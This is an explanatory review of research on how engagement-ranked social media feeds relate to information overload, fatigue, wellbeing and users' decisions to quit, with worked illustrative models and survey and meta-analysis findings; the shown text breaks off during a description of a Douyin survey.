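# Information overload and quitting recommender-driven platforms: the evidence on wellbeing, helplessness and withdrawal

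## Background: algorithmic feeds, overload and withdrawal

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how that user will respond. On social media, it produces the feed, the stream of posts people see when they open TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or X. Critics say these feeds give people more than they can take in, make them anxious and leave them feeling that they have lost control of their attention. Some users cut back, take breaks or close their accounts. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool for building one's own feed, describes a gap between how people use social media in the moment and how they later wish they had used it, and links that gap to compulsive habits and decisions to deactivate accounts.

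It is harder to establish whether the recommender system itself makes users unhappy, because they encounter it together with other people's posts, an interface that makes scrolling easy and, often, their friends.

### How a ranked feed works

The large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, their systems select candidate posts, rank them, and assemble the results into a feed.

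A feed starts with a pool of candidate posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gathers recent posts from a Facebook user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out those it has flagged for breaking its rules. According to its documentation, X's For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow (X, 2026). To find them, the software turns the user's history and every available post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts that best match the user. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. If the pool is very large, the system may narrow it in stages. In Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model picks about 1,000 videos, and the system then scores only the top 200.

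For each candidate post, X's model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking the post, replying to it, pausing on it and blocking its author. Facebook uses more than 100 prediction models. Some estimate how long the user will watch a video or whether the user will comment, and others estimate whether the user would say in a survey that the post was worth their time.

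The system must then turn many predictions into one number. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + wₙ × P(report)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X's documentation doesn't give the values, but an example with invented weights shows how much they matter. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A friend's holiday photo with a 20 per cent chance of a like, a 2 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.1 per cent chance of a report scores 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.35. A stranger's angry post with a 10 per cent chance of a like, an 8 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.4 per cent chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.70. The angry post ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like it. If the company lowered the weight of a reply to 1 and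 the predictions stayed the same, the photo would score 0.17 and the angry post −0.02, so the photo would rank higher.

The system sorts the posts by score and makes some adjustments. X lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, and Facebook avoids showing several posts from one page in a row, then inserts recommended posts and advertisements. The system uses the user's responses to make its next predictions. These include viewing a post as well as liking or commenting on it, so a person trains the feed without deciding to.

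This method is usually called engagement-based ranking, because it orders posts mostly by predicted clicks, watch time, likes, comments or shares. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper by platform staff and academics, reports that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of additional terms, and that most platforms give substantial weight to measures of a post's quality. Engagement is a stand-in for what people enjoy, and may diverge from what they want. Ranking by engagement does not require personalisation, which means selecting posts for one user based on that user's past behaviour. A list of the most popular posts on a site also ranks by engagement, but it can be the same for everyone.

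A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It needs no predictions, and the user shapes it by following and unfollowing. Facebook has one in its Feeds tab, with advertisements mixed in. Moving from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes which posts appear, as well as their order. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, only half the posts considered for X's For You feed come from sources the user has opted to see, and a chronological feed drops the rest. A chronological feed can also run out of new posts, so someone who follows sixty accounts will eventually scroll down to yesterday's.

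People use chronological feeds less than algorithmic ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. They also cite a long-running test group at Twitter (now X) that saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. The feeds in such tests are only approximately chronological, since the companies typically leave some quality filters and rules for variety in place.

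### Recommenders as a remedy for overload

The first recommender systems were meant to reduce information overload. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) described an experimental mail system at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, built because email was leaving users "inundated by a huge stream of incoming documents". Readers recorded their reactions to what they read, and others could filter by those reactions. A user with no time for a busy newsgroup could see only the messages that three trusted colleagues had answered.

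Two years later Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, automated the choice of whom to trust. Their system worked on Usenet, a network of more than 8,000 discussion groups carrying over 100 megabytes a day. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the software found people whose past ratings agreed and used their opinions to predict how much each reader would like a new article. One reason they gave for building it was that sifting through articles for the few good ones was so frustrating that readers often "stop reading netnews altogether". Pattie Maes of MIT, who built software agents to sort mail, also expected such tools to help. In a 1995 interview in an archive at Elon University, she said they would make people feel more comfortable with the overload of information and "more in control".

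Meta still justifies ranking on the grounds that most people have more in their feed than they could browse in one session. Recommender systems are meant to relieve overload, so the claim that they cause it is somewhat puzzling. Part of the explanation may be how much the filters have changed. Tapestry's users wrote their own rules, and GroupLens relied on deliberate ratings. GroupLens also recorded how many seconds people spent on each article, but did not yet use those times in its predictions. Viewing time is now one of the main things that video platforms try to predict.

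### Overload, fatigue and problematic use

Information overload occurs when a person receives more information than they can process. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, trace the idea through management research, which usually depicts it as an inverted U. As people receive more information, their decisions improve up to a point, after which accuracy falls quickly. Under one classic definition, overload occurs when a task requires a person to process more information than they can in the time available. Novel, ambiguous or complex information uses up capacity faster.

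The definition fits work tasks better than scrolling, which has no set task, so it is hard to say how much processing it requires. Eppler and Mengis also describe a subjective approach, which treats feelings of stress, confusion or pressure as the sign of overload. It relies on interviews and surveys, while the objective approach uses experiments. A survey that asks social media users whether they feel overwhelmed measures overload in this subjective sense, but does not show that they have passed the top of the curve. Arnold, Goldschmitt and Rigotti (2023), in *Dealing with information overload*, found no single definition that all disciplines accept. Research on social media adds communication overload, from too many messages and contacts, and system feature overload, from too many functions, but recommender systems have little to do with either.

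Overload also differs from the anxiety it may produce. *Platform-based academic interaction and self-regulated learning in a WeChat-centered social media environment* models overload as a demand, perceived control as a person's judgement of whether they can manage that demand, and information anxiety as the worry and tension that may follow. One person can be untroubled by a large number of posts while another feels helpless with a modest number. Learned helplessness is a narrower concept. It refers to passivity that follows experience of outcomes a person cannot control and persists where control is possible.

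Social media fatigue is self-reported exhaustion with social media and loss of interest in using it. Ravindran and colleagues' 2014 definition, which appears in *Unveiling the Dynamics*, includes annoyance, anger, disappointment and guardedness as well as tiredness. According to *The development and validation of a social media fatigue scale*, the generally accepted meaning is a tendency to withdraw from social media because of feeling overwhelmed. This definition combines a cause (overload), a feeling and a consequence (withdrawal). In questionnaires based on it, fatigue will correlate with overload and with the wish to leave partly because the definition already includes both.

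Problematic use is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with daily life. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Long hours alone do not qualify, since a person may watch videos for three hours a day without regretting it or neglecting anything. Problematic use also differs from fatigue, which makes a person want to use the platform less. A person can have both, for example if they are sick of an app but still open it forty times a day.

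### Wellbeing and withdrawal

Wellbeing is the broadest of the outcomes. Studies usually measure it through satisfaction with life and the balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and many add symptoms of depression, anxiety or loneliness. These measures may not change together. For example, a feed might irritate people every evening without changing their satisfaction with life.

Voluntary withdrawal covers any decision by a user to cut back, take a break, delete an app or close an account. Nassen, Vandebosch and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-out, abstain, unplug*, include temporary and permanent disconnection from a device, a platform or a single tool. Farooq, Dahabiyeh and Maier (2023), in *Social media discontinuation*, use "discontinuation" only for leaving. The examples of "nonuse" in *A study on the relationship between the intensity of mobile social media* are much broader, ranging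 from uninstalling an app to ignoring messages and browsing silently. People who browse silently may still spend as much time on the recommended feed as before.

Discontinuance intention is a survey measure of whether people plan to use a platform less or stop using it, and many who say they do may never act on it. In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly assign people to leave a platform for a set time and compare them with people who stay. Participants leave because they were asked to, often for money, so these experiments can measure the effects of leaving but cannot explain why other people quit by choice.

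### Reading a standardised effect

Studies of wellbeing use different questionnaires, and one point on a 7-point scale is a bigger step than one point on a 21-point scale. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose an anxiety questionnaire runs from 0 to 21 and its scores have an SD of 5 points. After a month, people who stayed on a platform average 7 and people who left average 6. The difference is 1 point, or 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 SD. Some papers write this as 0.2σ, or as g = 0.2 after a small correction for sample size.

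If the scores follow a bell curve, the average leaver in this example is less anxious than about 58 per cent of the stayers, a modest shift from the 50 per cent expected if leaving had no effect. An average fall of 0.2 SD could mean that every leaver's score fell by 1 point, or that scores fell by 5 points for one leaver in five and did not change for the rest.

Detecting small effects also requires large studies. An experiment with two equal groups needs about 400 people in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD at the usual significance threshold, and about 6,300 in each for 0.05 SD. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom shift measures such as wellbeing by enough for a typical experiment to detect. A null result in such an experiment could mean no effect or a small one, which might still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

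### Four comparisons

To claim that something causes harm is to compare what happened with what would have happened if something had been different, and much of the disagreement about feeds comes from people making different comparisons. For example, a user might watch a video of a road accident to the end. The feed then shows another, then a dozen more, and an hour later the user puts the phone down feeling anxious. What counts as the cause of the anxiety depends on which part of this sequence one imagines changing.

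One could compare an evening with the app to the same evening without it, which is the comparison that matters most to a person thinking of quitting. The difference reflects everything the app brings, including friends' messages and lost sleep, and depends on what the user would do instead. If the user would otherwise have watched accident reports on television, leaving may make no difference, however upsetting the app's videos were. Even if leaving helps, the comparison doesn't show whether the ranking caused the harm.

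Another option is to keep the app and change the ranking. A chronological feed might still have delivered the same run of posts about accidents if the user follows several accounts that post them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of feed with 806 Twitter users. Each person saw the first ten tweets from the platform's engagement-based ranking and the first ten from a chronological feed, and reported how each tweet made them feel. The engagement-based selection raised readers' anxiety by 0.12 SD and their anger by 0.27 SD. These are reactions to single tweets, not measures of lasting distress. Fixing the number of tweets is important because people ordinarily spend less time on a chronological feed, so a trial that simply switches the feed mixes the effect of different posts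 with the effect of fewer posts. Such trials also don't affect the people who write the posts, who still write for an audience that the ranking selects.

A comparison of posts measures how the accident videos affect viewers, regardless of how the videos reached them. A researcher could show one group twelve accident videos and another group twelve cookery videos. If the first group becomes more anxious, the videos are distressing, and they would be distressing in a group chat too. The recommender system's contribution depends on how many more accident videos it delivers than some other ranking would. If it adds six per session, each raises anxiety by half a point, and the effects simply add up, the ranking is responsible for a three-point increase. A ranking that adds no accident videos is not responsible for any increase, even though the videos are just as upsetting.

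The last possibility is to change the interface but keep the same videos in the same order. The next video might wait for a tap before it plays, or the feed might stop after twenty minutes. El Malki and colleagues describe an existing tool, OneSec, that inserts a delay before an app opens. If making it easier to stop leads the user to stop after the third accident video, then the design of the screen contributed to their watching the other eleven.

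Interface and ranking are hard to separate completely. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that TikTok, by showing one video at a time and waiting for a swipe, gives its algorithm very detailed information about how long each person is willing to watch. A different interface would therefore give the algorithm different data and in time change what it recommends. Because causes can interact in this way, the four answers need not add up to 100 per cent. If anxiety arises only when distressing videos, a ranking that repeats them and an interface with no stopping point all coincide, removing any one of the three would remove all the anxiety. Three careful experiments could then each attribute the entire harm to a different cause.

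## Theory: how a feed that filters information could still overload people

A recommender system filters out most of the posts people could have seen. It can still overload them, but only if it leads them to take in more posts than they otherwise would or picks posts that take more effort. Theories of overload come largely from research on office work and shopping, and they describe what happens to people who take in too much. To explain why people keep scrolling past that point, researchers have used models of self-control from economics.

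### The inverted U

Eppler and Mengis trace the inverted U to work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert in 1967. Driver and Streufert (1969) extended it in *Integrative Complexity*, proposing that people's responses to the complexity, unpleasantness and pleasantness of what reaches them follow a curve, and that there is an optimal load. If they are right about pleasantness, a feed containing only things its user enjoys could still be too much for them.

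The curve turns down because people past the peak stop using what they receive. They leave new items out of their decisions, struggle to set priorities and find it harder to recall what they read earlier. The peak comes at a heavier load for some people than for others. Schroder and colleagues thought handling a fairly heavy load raises a person's capacity, up to a point, and later researchers added that skill, experience and motivation also matter. A daily TikTok user may therefore cope with a feed that would overload a newcomer.

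Researchers have disputed the curve, and early marketing studies contradicted one another, partly because of problems with their methods. Still, Eppler and Mengis report wide agreement that a heavy load can make decisions slower or less accurate. Scrolling has no set task, so applying the curve to a feed means replacing accuracy with something vaguer, such as how much a person enjoys the feed or how useful they find it.

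### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how better selection and longer sessions can pull in opposite directions. Suppose the first post in a session is worth 10 points to a user. Each later post is worth 80 per cent as much as the one before, because the ranker puts the best posts first and the user's interest fades. The k-th post is then worth 10 × 0.8^(k−1). Each post also costs 2 points of effort to process, so after n posts:

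net value = 10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.8) − 2n

The eighth post adds 2.1 points, slightly more than it takes away, but the ninth adds only 1.7, which is less than it takes away. The user therefore does best to stop after eight, with a net value of about 26 points. A user who reads thirty ends up at about −10, worse off than if they hadn't opened the app.

Now suppose a better ranker finds posts that hold their value, so that each is worth 90 per cent as much as the last.

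| | Best stopping point | Net value there | After 30 posts | After 60 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranker (0.8) | 8 posts | 26 | −10 | −70 |
| Better ranker (0.9) | 16 posts | 49 | 36 | −20 |

For someone who always views thirty posts, the better ranker reduces overload, turning a loss of 10 into a gain of 36. But thirty posts is past the peak with either ranker, and a more appealing feed may keep people scrolling longer. If the better ranker lengthens the session from thirty posts to sixty, the user goes from −10 to −20, so the improvement helps only if people stop soon enough.

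### Why people might not stop

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest may eat nearly all the chips while hoping the host will move the bowl. A host who takes the eating as a sign of enjoyment will refill it and make the problem worse. In their model, the platform company, like the host, wants users to be happy but can observe only what they do, so the problem would arise even if the company had no interest in advertising revenue.

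The model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and measures value from the reflective side. After each post, there is a probability p that impulse carries the user straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the impulse is absent, the user can decide whether to leave. Each post is worth v on average for as long as the user remains interested, and uses up time worth W, the value of doing something else. After each post, there is a probability q that the interest continues. Once it has gone, further posts are worth nothing, but the user can't leave until a post fails to trigger the impulse. An average session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part:

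posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.9, values chosen only for illustration. With no moreishness, the user views 10 posts and gains 20. At p = 0.8, the session lengthens to 14 posts and the gain falls to 16. At p = 0.95, the user views 29 posts and gains only 1. At p = 0.96, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the user stays away, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". As p rose, the company would see use increase steadily until the user suddenly left.

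Sessions can also lengthen because the company has made its posts more valuable (higher v) and interesting for longer (higher q), in which case people gain more. Session length alone doesn't show which kind of change has happened. If posts become both more moreish and more valuable, use and value can both rise for a while before value starts to fall.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that ranking for engagement comes close to serving users well if no posts are very moreish and all have roughly equal value. When the most engaging posts are not the best ones for users, they may be more moreish, or they may be less valuable but take longer to satisfy, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. To find out whether its content is moreish, a company could ask people how they feel after sessions of different lengths, or check whether the number of visitors falls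 while those who remain stay longer.

The model makes the strong assumptions that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth and that posts come at random from a pool that does not change in response to what users do. It is also mainly a theory of wasted time, so an evening lost to undemanding videos would count the same whether or not the person felt any strain. To be a theory of overload, it has to include the effort of processing posts among the downsides of a visit, as the invented example does.

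### Missing stopping points

An interface can make people want to keep scrolling without changing the posts. Infinite scroll automatically adds posts to the bottom of the page, and *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) describes it as lengthening sessions by reducing the mental and physical effort of continuing. The paper also links infinite feeds to normative dissociation, an everyday state of absorption that becomes a problem when people feel they have lost control of what they are doing. Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* that autoplay and one-swipe switching remove the moments when people would otherwise choose whether to continue. They expect this to matter more when people are tired, bored or upset, and less when they are committed to doing something else.

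Ge and colleagues also consider intermittent reward. Good videos appear unpredictably among duller ones, so people may keep swiping even when the average video is not very satisfying. Ge and colleagues regard this explanation as unproven for short video because studies have not separated the effect of unpredictability from the effects of novelty or video quality.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break reminder as an item in the feed that has little value or moreishness but leaves the user's interest intact. Suppose breaks replace one post in ten in the illustration above, and each break has p = 0, v = 0 and q = 0.99. With very moreish posts (p = 0.9), the session falls from 19 items to about 15 and the user's gain rises from 11 to about 14. If the posts aren't moreish at all, the breaks only interrupt someone who is enjoying the posts, and the gain falls from 20 to about 19. The effect of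 an interface therefore depends on the posts it displays. The model leaves out habituation, which may weaken the benefit. Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (*Scrolling in the Deep*, 2025) point out that users become desensitised to prompts that take no account of their situation.

### Repetition and the feedback loop

A ranker that learns from past behaviour may keep showing people whatever held their attention before. *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble* (Sukiennik, Gao and Li, 2024) studies narrow exposure within a user's broader interests. For example, someone who likes cookery, football and history might see little but football.

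The twentieth football clip in a feed is probably worth less than the first. If repetition made each post in the invented example worth only 70 per cent as much as the last, the best stopping point would come after five posts, with a net value of about 18, even though each post took no more capacity to process. Still, it isn't obvious that repetition should cause overload, because novel information uses up more capacity and the twentieth clip ought to be easier to process than the first.

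Repetition may also take effort to read. In *From information quality to episodic discontinuation intention* (2026), Tang, Wu and colleagues asked 123 students to read four travel posts in the style of the Chinese app Xiaohongshu. Some posts covered the facts in about 280 words, while others repeated and paraphrased them over about 580. When the information was accurate, students rated their mental load at 2.89 on a five-point scale for the repetitive posts and 2.35 for the shorter ones. The repetitive posts were twice as long, so length could explain much of the difference. Repetition within a post also differs from a run of similar videos, which a user can swipe past.

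The feedback loop could make repetition worse over time. Ge and colleagues propose that what people watch changes their next feed, which affects their attention and mood, and then what they watch next. The feed may narrow in emotional tone as well as topic. They stress that personalisation need not have this effect, because rankers can add variety and users can search for something new. Researchers could test the theory's prediction that people whose feeds narrow will later scroll more automatically, even after allowing for total use and earlier vulnerability. Adding variety from outside should weaken this link. The studies behind the proposal have not tested the whole sequence.

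The outcome also depends on which behaviour the system learns from. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional responses, so algorithms learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a simulated user whose opinion can drift in response to recommendations. A user with a fixed clicking habit could end up worse off than if they had never clicked, particularly when the recommendations were far from their original opinion. A user who clicked less as their opinion drifted avoided that loss, but the platform gained most from the user with the fixed habit.

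In principle, people can protect themselves by changing how they respond. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the Kleinberg model to study how much foresight this takes. In its model, users decide deliberately whether to engage with a post, but impulse determines how long they spend on it, and the algorithm benefits from the time spent. To steer the feed, a user may have to skip an appealing post now to get better recommendations later, which makes sense only if they give enough weight to the future.

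### From overload to quitting

In the Kleinberg model, people quit because a visit is no longer worth the time it will take. In the stressor-strain-outcome model, which researchers have often applied to social media fatigue, they quit because they are exhausted. This second model comes from research on burnout. Koeske and Koeske (1993), in *A Preliminary Test of a Stress-Strain-Outcome Model for Reconceptualizing the Burnout Phenomenon*, surveyed 91 social workers. Those under more stress at work (the stressor) were more emotionally exhausted (the strain), and those who were more exhausted were more dissatisfied and more inclined to quit (the outcomes). The survey found no direct effect of stress on the outcomes, as the model predicts, but a sample of 91 could easily miss a modest one. Exhausted workers were less inclined to quit if they had social support or felt that they were accomplishing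 something.

For social media, the stressor is overload, the strain is fatigue and the outcome is the intention to quit. *Empirical investigation of the impact of overload on the discontinuous usage intentions* (2022) adds fear of missing out as a second strain among short-video users, and *Perceived Information Overload and Intention to Discontinue Use of Short-Form Video* adds maladaptive coping. Most of the tests are surveys, which can show that the answers are correlated but can't easily show that overload came first.

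In this model, the recommender system matters only if it contributes to the stressor. In *Personalized Algorithms*, an undergraduate thesis at Lehigh University, Cialone (2024) describes a version that begins with "greedy" recommendation, in which the algorithm picks whatever is most rewarding at each step, regardless of long-term effects. This is supposed to make feeds narrower, more repetitive and more overwhelming, and so exhaust users and make them want to leave.

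The experiment by Tang and colleagues only partly fits the chain. Inaccurate, repetitive posts produced the highest mental load and the strongest wish to stop reading (3.98 out of 5). Yet students reported less fatigue after these posts than after inaccurate posts that were not repetitive (3.32 against 4.10). If fatigue were the only route from load to stopping, the wish to stop should have weakened too. Tang and colleagues put another step between load and fatigue, in which readers judge whether the content still deserves attention. Students also judged the inaccurate, repetitive posts most negatively. They may have wanted to stop because reading on seemed pointless, which is closer to the reasoning of users in the Kleinberg model than to burnout.

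The two explanations predict that different people will quit. If exhaustion drives people away, those who leave should be tired of the app and getting little pleasure from it, though friends on the platform might keep some exhausted users from leaving. If the Kleinberg model is right, some of those who leave will be heavy users who still enjoy much of what they watch but know they will watch too much.

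### The case that relevance relieves overload

The rival prediction is that a more accurate recommender system leaves people less overloaded. Eppler and Mengis list abundant irrelevant information as one cause of overload, and filters and customised information as remedies. Cialone cites several studies in support, including one from 2012 in which Koroleva and colleagues treat accurate filtering and ranking as necessary for relieving overload on social networks. El Malki and colleagues describe Eddi, an earlier tool that grouped the posts in a feed by topic. Its users found it less overwhelming than a chronological feed. However, they chose which topics to browse, so this result is better evidence for filtering in general than for ranking by predicted engagement.

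According to Cialone, Lee and colleagues expected people who found their feeds more relevant to feel less overloaded, but found no such relationship in a 2016 survey. One possible explanation is that relevance relieves overload when people see a modest number of posts but adds to it when they see many. Cialone also suggests that people dismiss irrelevant videos quickly but think about those that apply to their own lives, so a well-chosen feed could require more thought per video.

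These two ideas are compatible. In the invented example, the better ranker is never worse for the same number of posts, because every post subtracts 2 points whichever ranker chose it. If its more relevant posts instead subtracted 3 points each, the user would still be better off with it after thirty posts (6 against −10) but worse off after sixty (−80 against −70). The advantage would switch to the other ranker at about fifty posts. A threshold like this could hide any overall relationship in a survey of light and heavy users.

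### What each account predicts when personalisation is switched off

Switching off personalisation replaces posts chosen for each user with others, such as those most popular among all users. The predictions depend on whether people still view as many posts.

| Account | If people view the same number of posts | If people choose when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance relieves overload | Overload rises, because more of the posts are irrelevant. | Overload rises, unless people give up early. |
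| Inverted U | The result depends on whether the new posts take more or less effort to process. | Overload falls among people who had been viewing too many posts and now view fewer. |
| Inconsistent preferences | People gain less if the personalised posts were more valuable to them. | If the personalised posts were more moreish, sessions shorten. People may be more satisfied while using the app less. |
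| Missing stopping points | Little changes. | Little changes while autoplay and infinite scroll remain. |
| Repetition and the feedback loop | Posts become more varied, so interest fades more slowly. | Automatic scrolling weakens over time, because the feed no longer adapts to it. |
| Stressor-strain-outcome | Fatigue and the intention to quit move in the same direction as overload. | The same. |

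A fall in use would not show whether the old feed had been exploiting people's impulses or had simply been better, since people would spend less time on the new feed in either case. A more informative study would measure overload with the number of posts fixed, as in the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues, and then measure satisfaction when people can stop whenever they like. Fixing the time is not enough, because people may swipe through dull videos faster. In Cialone's own experiment, 44 students found their personalised TikTok feeds more overwhelming than a hand-picked selection, but they spent an hour on each and the number of videos varied.

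## Surveys: overload, fatigue and the intention to quit

Most of the evidence on overload and quitting comes from questionnaires that people fill in once. Researchers typically ask social media users how overloaded and tired they feel and whether they plan to quit, then check how closely the answers correlate. The results usually fit the stressor-strain-outcome model, in which overload leads to fatigue, which leads to the intention to quit. But few of these surveys include questions about the recommender system.

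### Pooled correlations

The main statistic in this research is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. By convention, 0.10 is small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. Even a correlation of 0.50 leaves three-quarters of the variation in one answer unexplained by the other.

In their meta-analysis *Social Media Fatigue and Discontinuous Usage*, Liu, Mohamad and Azlan (2025) combined 107 studies with 57,865 participants. They found an average correlation of 0.50 between fatigue and discontinuous use, which includes cutting back, taking breaks and switching platforms as well as quitting. They also compared four kinds of overload.

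| Kind of overload | Meaning | Correlation with fatigue (95% interval) | Correlation with discontinuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Too many messages to keep up with | 0.55 (0.48 to 0.62) | 0.36 |
| Technology | Too many functions, or functions that are too complex | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) | 0.37 |
| Information | More information than a person can process | 0.48 (0.44 to 0.52) | 0.39 |
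| Social | Too many demands from other people | 0.44 (0.36 to 0.52) | 0.27 |

Of the kinds of overload, information overload is the one a ranked feed could most plausibly cause. It has the highest correlation with discontinuous use but only the third highest with fatigue, though the order is uncertain because the intervals overlap. *A Meta-Analytical Review of the Determinants of Social Media Discontinuance Intentions* (Feng, Su and He, 2023) combined 88 studies with 42,159 participants and found that fatigue had a strong correlation with information overload but only a medium one with messaging overload. Part of the disagreement may come from labels, since Feng and colleagues point out that researchers have used "communication overload" in several senses.

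The results behind these averages also vary widely. For the correlation between information overload and fatigue, Liu and colleagues estimate that 94 per cent of the variation among results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Because the studies differ so much, the correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Gender, age, type of platform and the pandemic did not explain the differences.

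People can also be tired of a platform without wanting to leave it. In the data that Liu and colleagues pooled, fear of missing out had a correlation of 0.35 with fatigue but only 0.13 with discontinuous use. Feng and colleagues found that addiction was positively correlated with fatigue but had no significant correlation with the intention to quit. Some users may be exhausted by a platform and still feel unable to do without it. People who got what they wanted from social media were much less likely to plan to leave (r = −0.60, from eight studies).

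### How much of the link runs through fatigue

Under the stressor-strain-outcome model, overload should make people want to quit mainly by exhausting them. Liu and colleagues tested this by fitting a path model, which is a set of linked regressions, to the pooled correlations. A path coefficient is how many SDs higher an outcome tends to be when one predictor is 1 SD higher and the others are the same.

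The results for communication overload fit the theory well. The path through fatigue has a coefficient of 0.17, and the direct path to discontinuous use is indistinguishable from zero. For information overload, the pattern is almost reversed, with coefficients of 0.04 through fatigue and 0.19 directly, so fatigue accounts for only about 17 per cent of its association with quitting. People may leave a crowded feed because they can't find anything useful in it, whether or not it tires them.

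The 17 per cent figure depends heavily on how Liu and colleagues set up their model. They included a path from information overload to communication overload, reasoning that people with too much to read may also feel they have too much to answer. Counting the route from information overload through communication overload and then fatigue adds 0.42 × 0.41 × 0.42 ≈ 0.07, which raises fatigue's share to about 36 per cent. A simpler model with only information overload, fatigue and discontinuous use would give a share of about 49 per cent from the same correlations.

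Other researchers have found the opposite pattern. In a Chinese-language meta-analysis, *The Mechanism of Social Media Overload and Fatigue on Users' Discontinuance Intention*, communication overload directly affects the intention to quit, while information overload affects it through fatigue. Fatigue probably accounts for some of the link between information overload and quitting, but we can't tell from these models how much.

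### Fatigue with AI-generated videos

Recent surveys have looked more closely at short-video apps, where the recommender system chooses nearly everything people watch. In *Perceived AIGC saturation and AI content fatigue on short-video platforms*, Wang and Tang (2026) asked whether AI-generated videos were tiring people out. In May 2026 they surveyed 513 adults in mainland China who used short-video apps at least three days a week and had noticed AI-generated videos on them.

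Participants rated statements from 1 to 7. Four statements were about how common AI videos seemed in their feeds, seven about how many of those videos were low quality, and four about how repetitive the stories were. Another four measured content overload, meaning the effort of identifying, filtering and judging AI videos. Six measured fatigue with AI videos, and the rest covered satisfaction and the intention to keep watching them.

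People who thought AI videos were more common also thought more of them were low quality (path coefficient 0.60), found them more repetitive (0.54) and reported more content overload (0.47). Fatigue was higher among people who thought more of the videos were low quality (0.38) and those who felt more overloaded (0.25). After adjusting for these judgements, the number of AI videos people thought they saw was not associated with fatigue. More fatigued people were less willing to keep watching AI videos (−0.63), but they could skip these videos without leaving the app.

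Repetition had no clear association with fatigue (0.04, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.12). This contrasts with the travel-post experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which repetitive text raised readers' mental load. One explanation, which Wang and Tang consider possible, is that people who find videos repetitive also tend to call them low-quality, so the estimated effect of low quality may include some of the effect of repetition. They also estimated 449 parameters from 513 people, so another sample might give noticeably different results.

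Fatigue with short video in general was the strongest predictor of fatigue with AI videos (0.53). People who are tired of the whole app may report being tired of anything they are asked about.

### Time spent and fatigue

If long sessions cause overload, people who spend more time on an app should be more tired of it. In *Perceived Time Spent on TikTok, Overall User Satisfaction, and Parallel Psychological Costs*, Zhang, Yang and Kim (2026) surveyed 306 American adults who had used TikTok (average age 44). Participants reported how much they felt they used TikTok, how satisfied they were with it, how tired they were of social media and how anxious they felt in social situations.

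Perceived time spent on TikTok had no clear association with fatigue. The coefficient was 0.07 (p = 0.24), which implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to 0.19. This rules out a strong straight-line relationship but not a modest one. People who felt they spent more time on TikTok were considerably more satisfied with it (0.53). They were also more anxious about social interaction (0.28), though this may be because anxious people prefer watching videos to going out. The model fitted the data only marginally, so the exact coefficients should be read with some caution.

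*When Professional Networking Becomes Exhausting* (2026), a survey of about 140 LinkedIn users, had a similar result. Passive use, such as reading without posting, was not significantly associated with information overload or fatigue, but the intention to quit correlated with both fatigue (0.56) and information overload (0.39).

These findings count against the idea that more scrolling means more overload, but they don't refute it. Tired people may cut back, which would hide any tendency for heavy use to tire them. If overload follows an inverted U, many users may also be below the peak, where extra posts do them no harm. People who enjoy an app may use it for hours without strain, while others may feel overwhelmed after ten minutes.

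### Whether relevant recommendations help

Few surveys ask people how well their recommendations suit them. Bai and Liu (2026), in *The dark side of algorithmic entertainment*, asked 649 users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They were 18 to 35 years old and used the app for an average of 1.9 hours a day. They rated statements from 1 to 5 about the precision of Douyin's recommendations, their enjoyment, their loss of control over viewing, addiction to short videos and cognitive fatigue (here meaning lapses in attention and memory).

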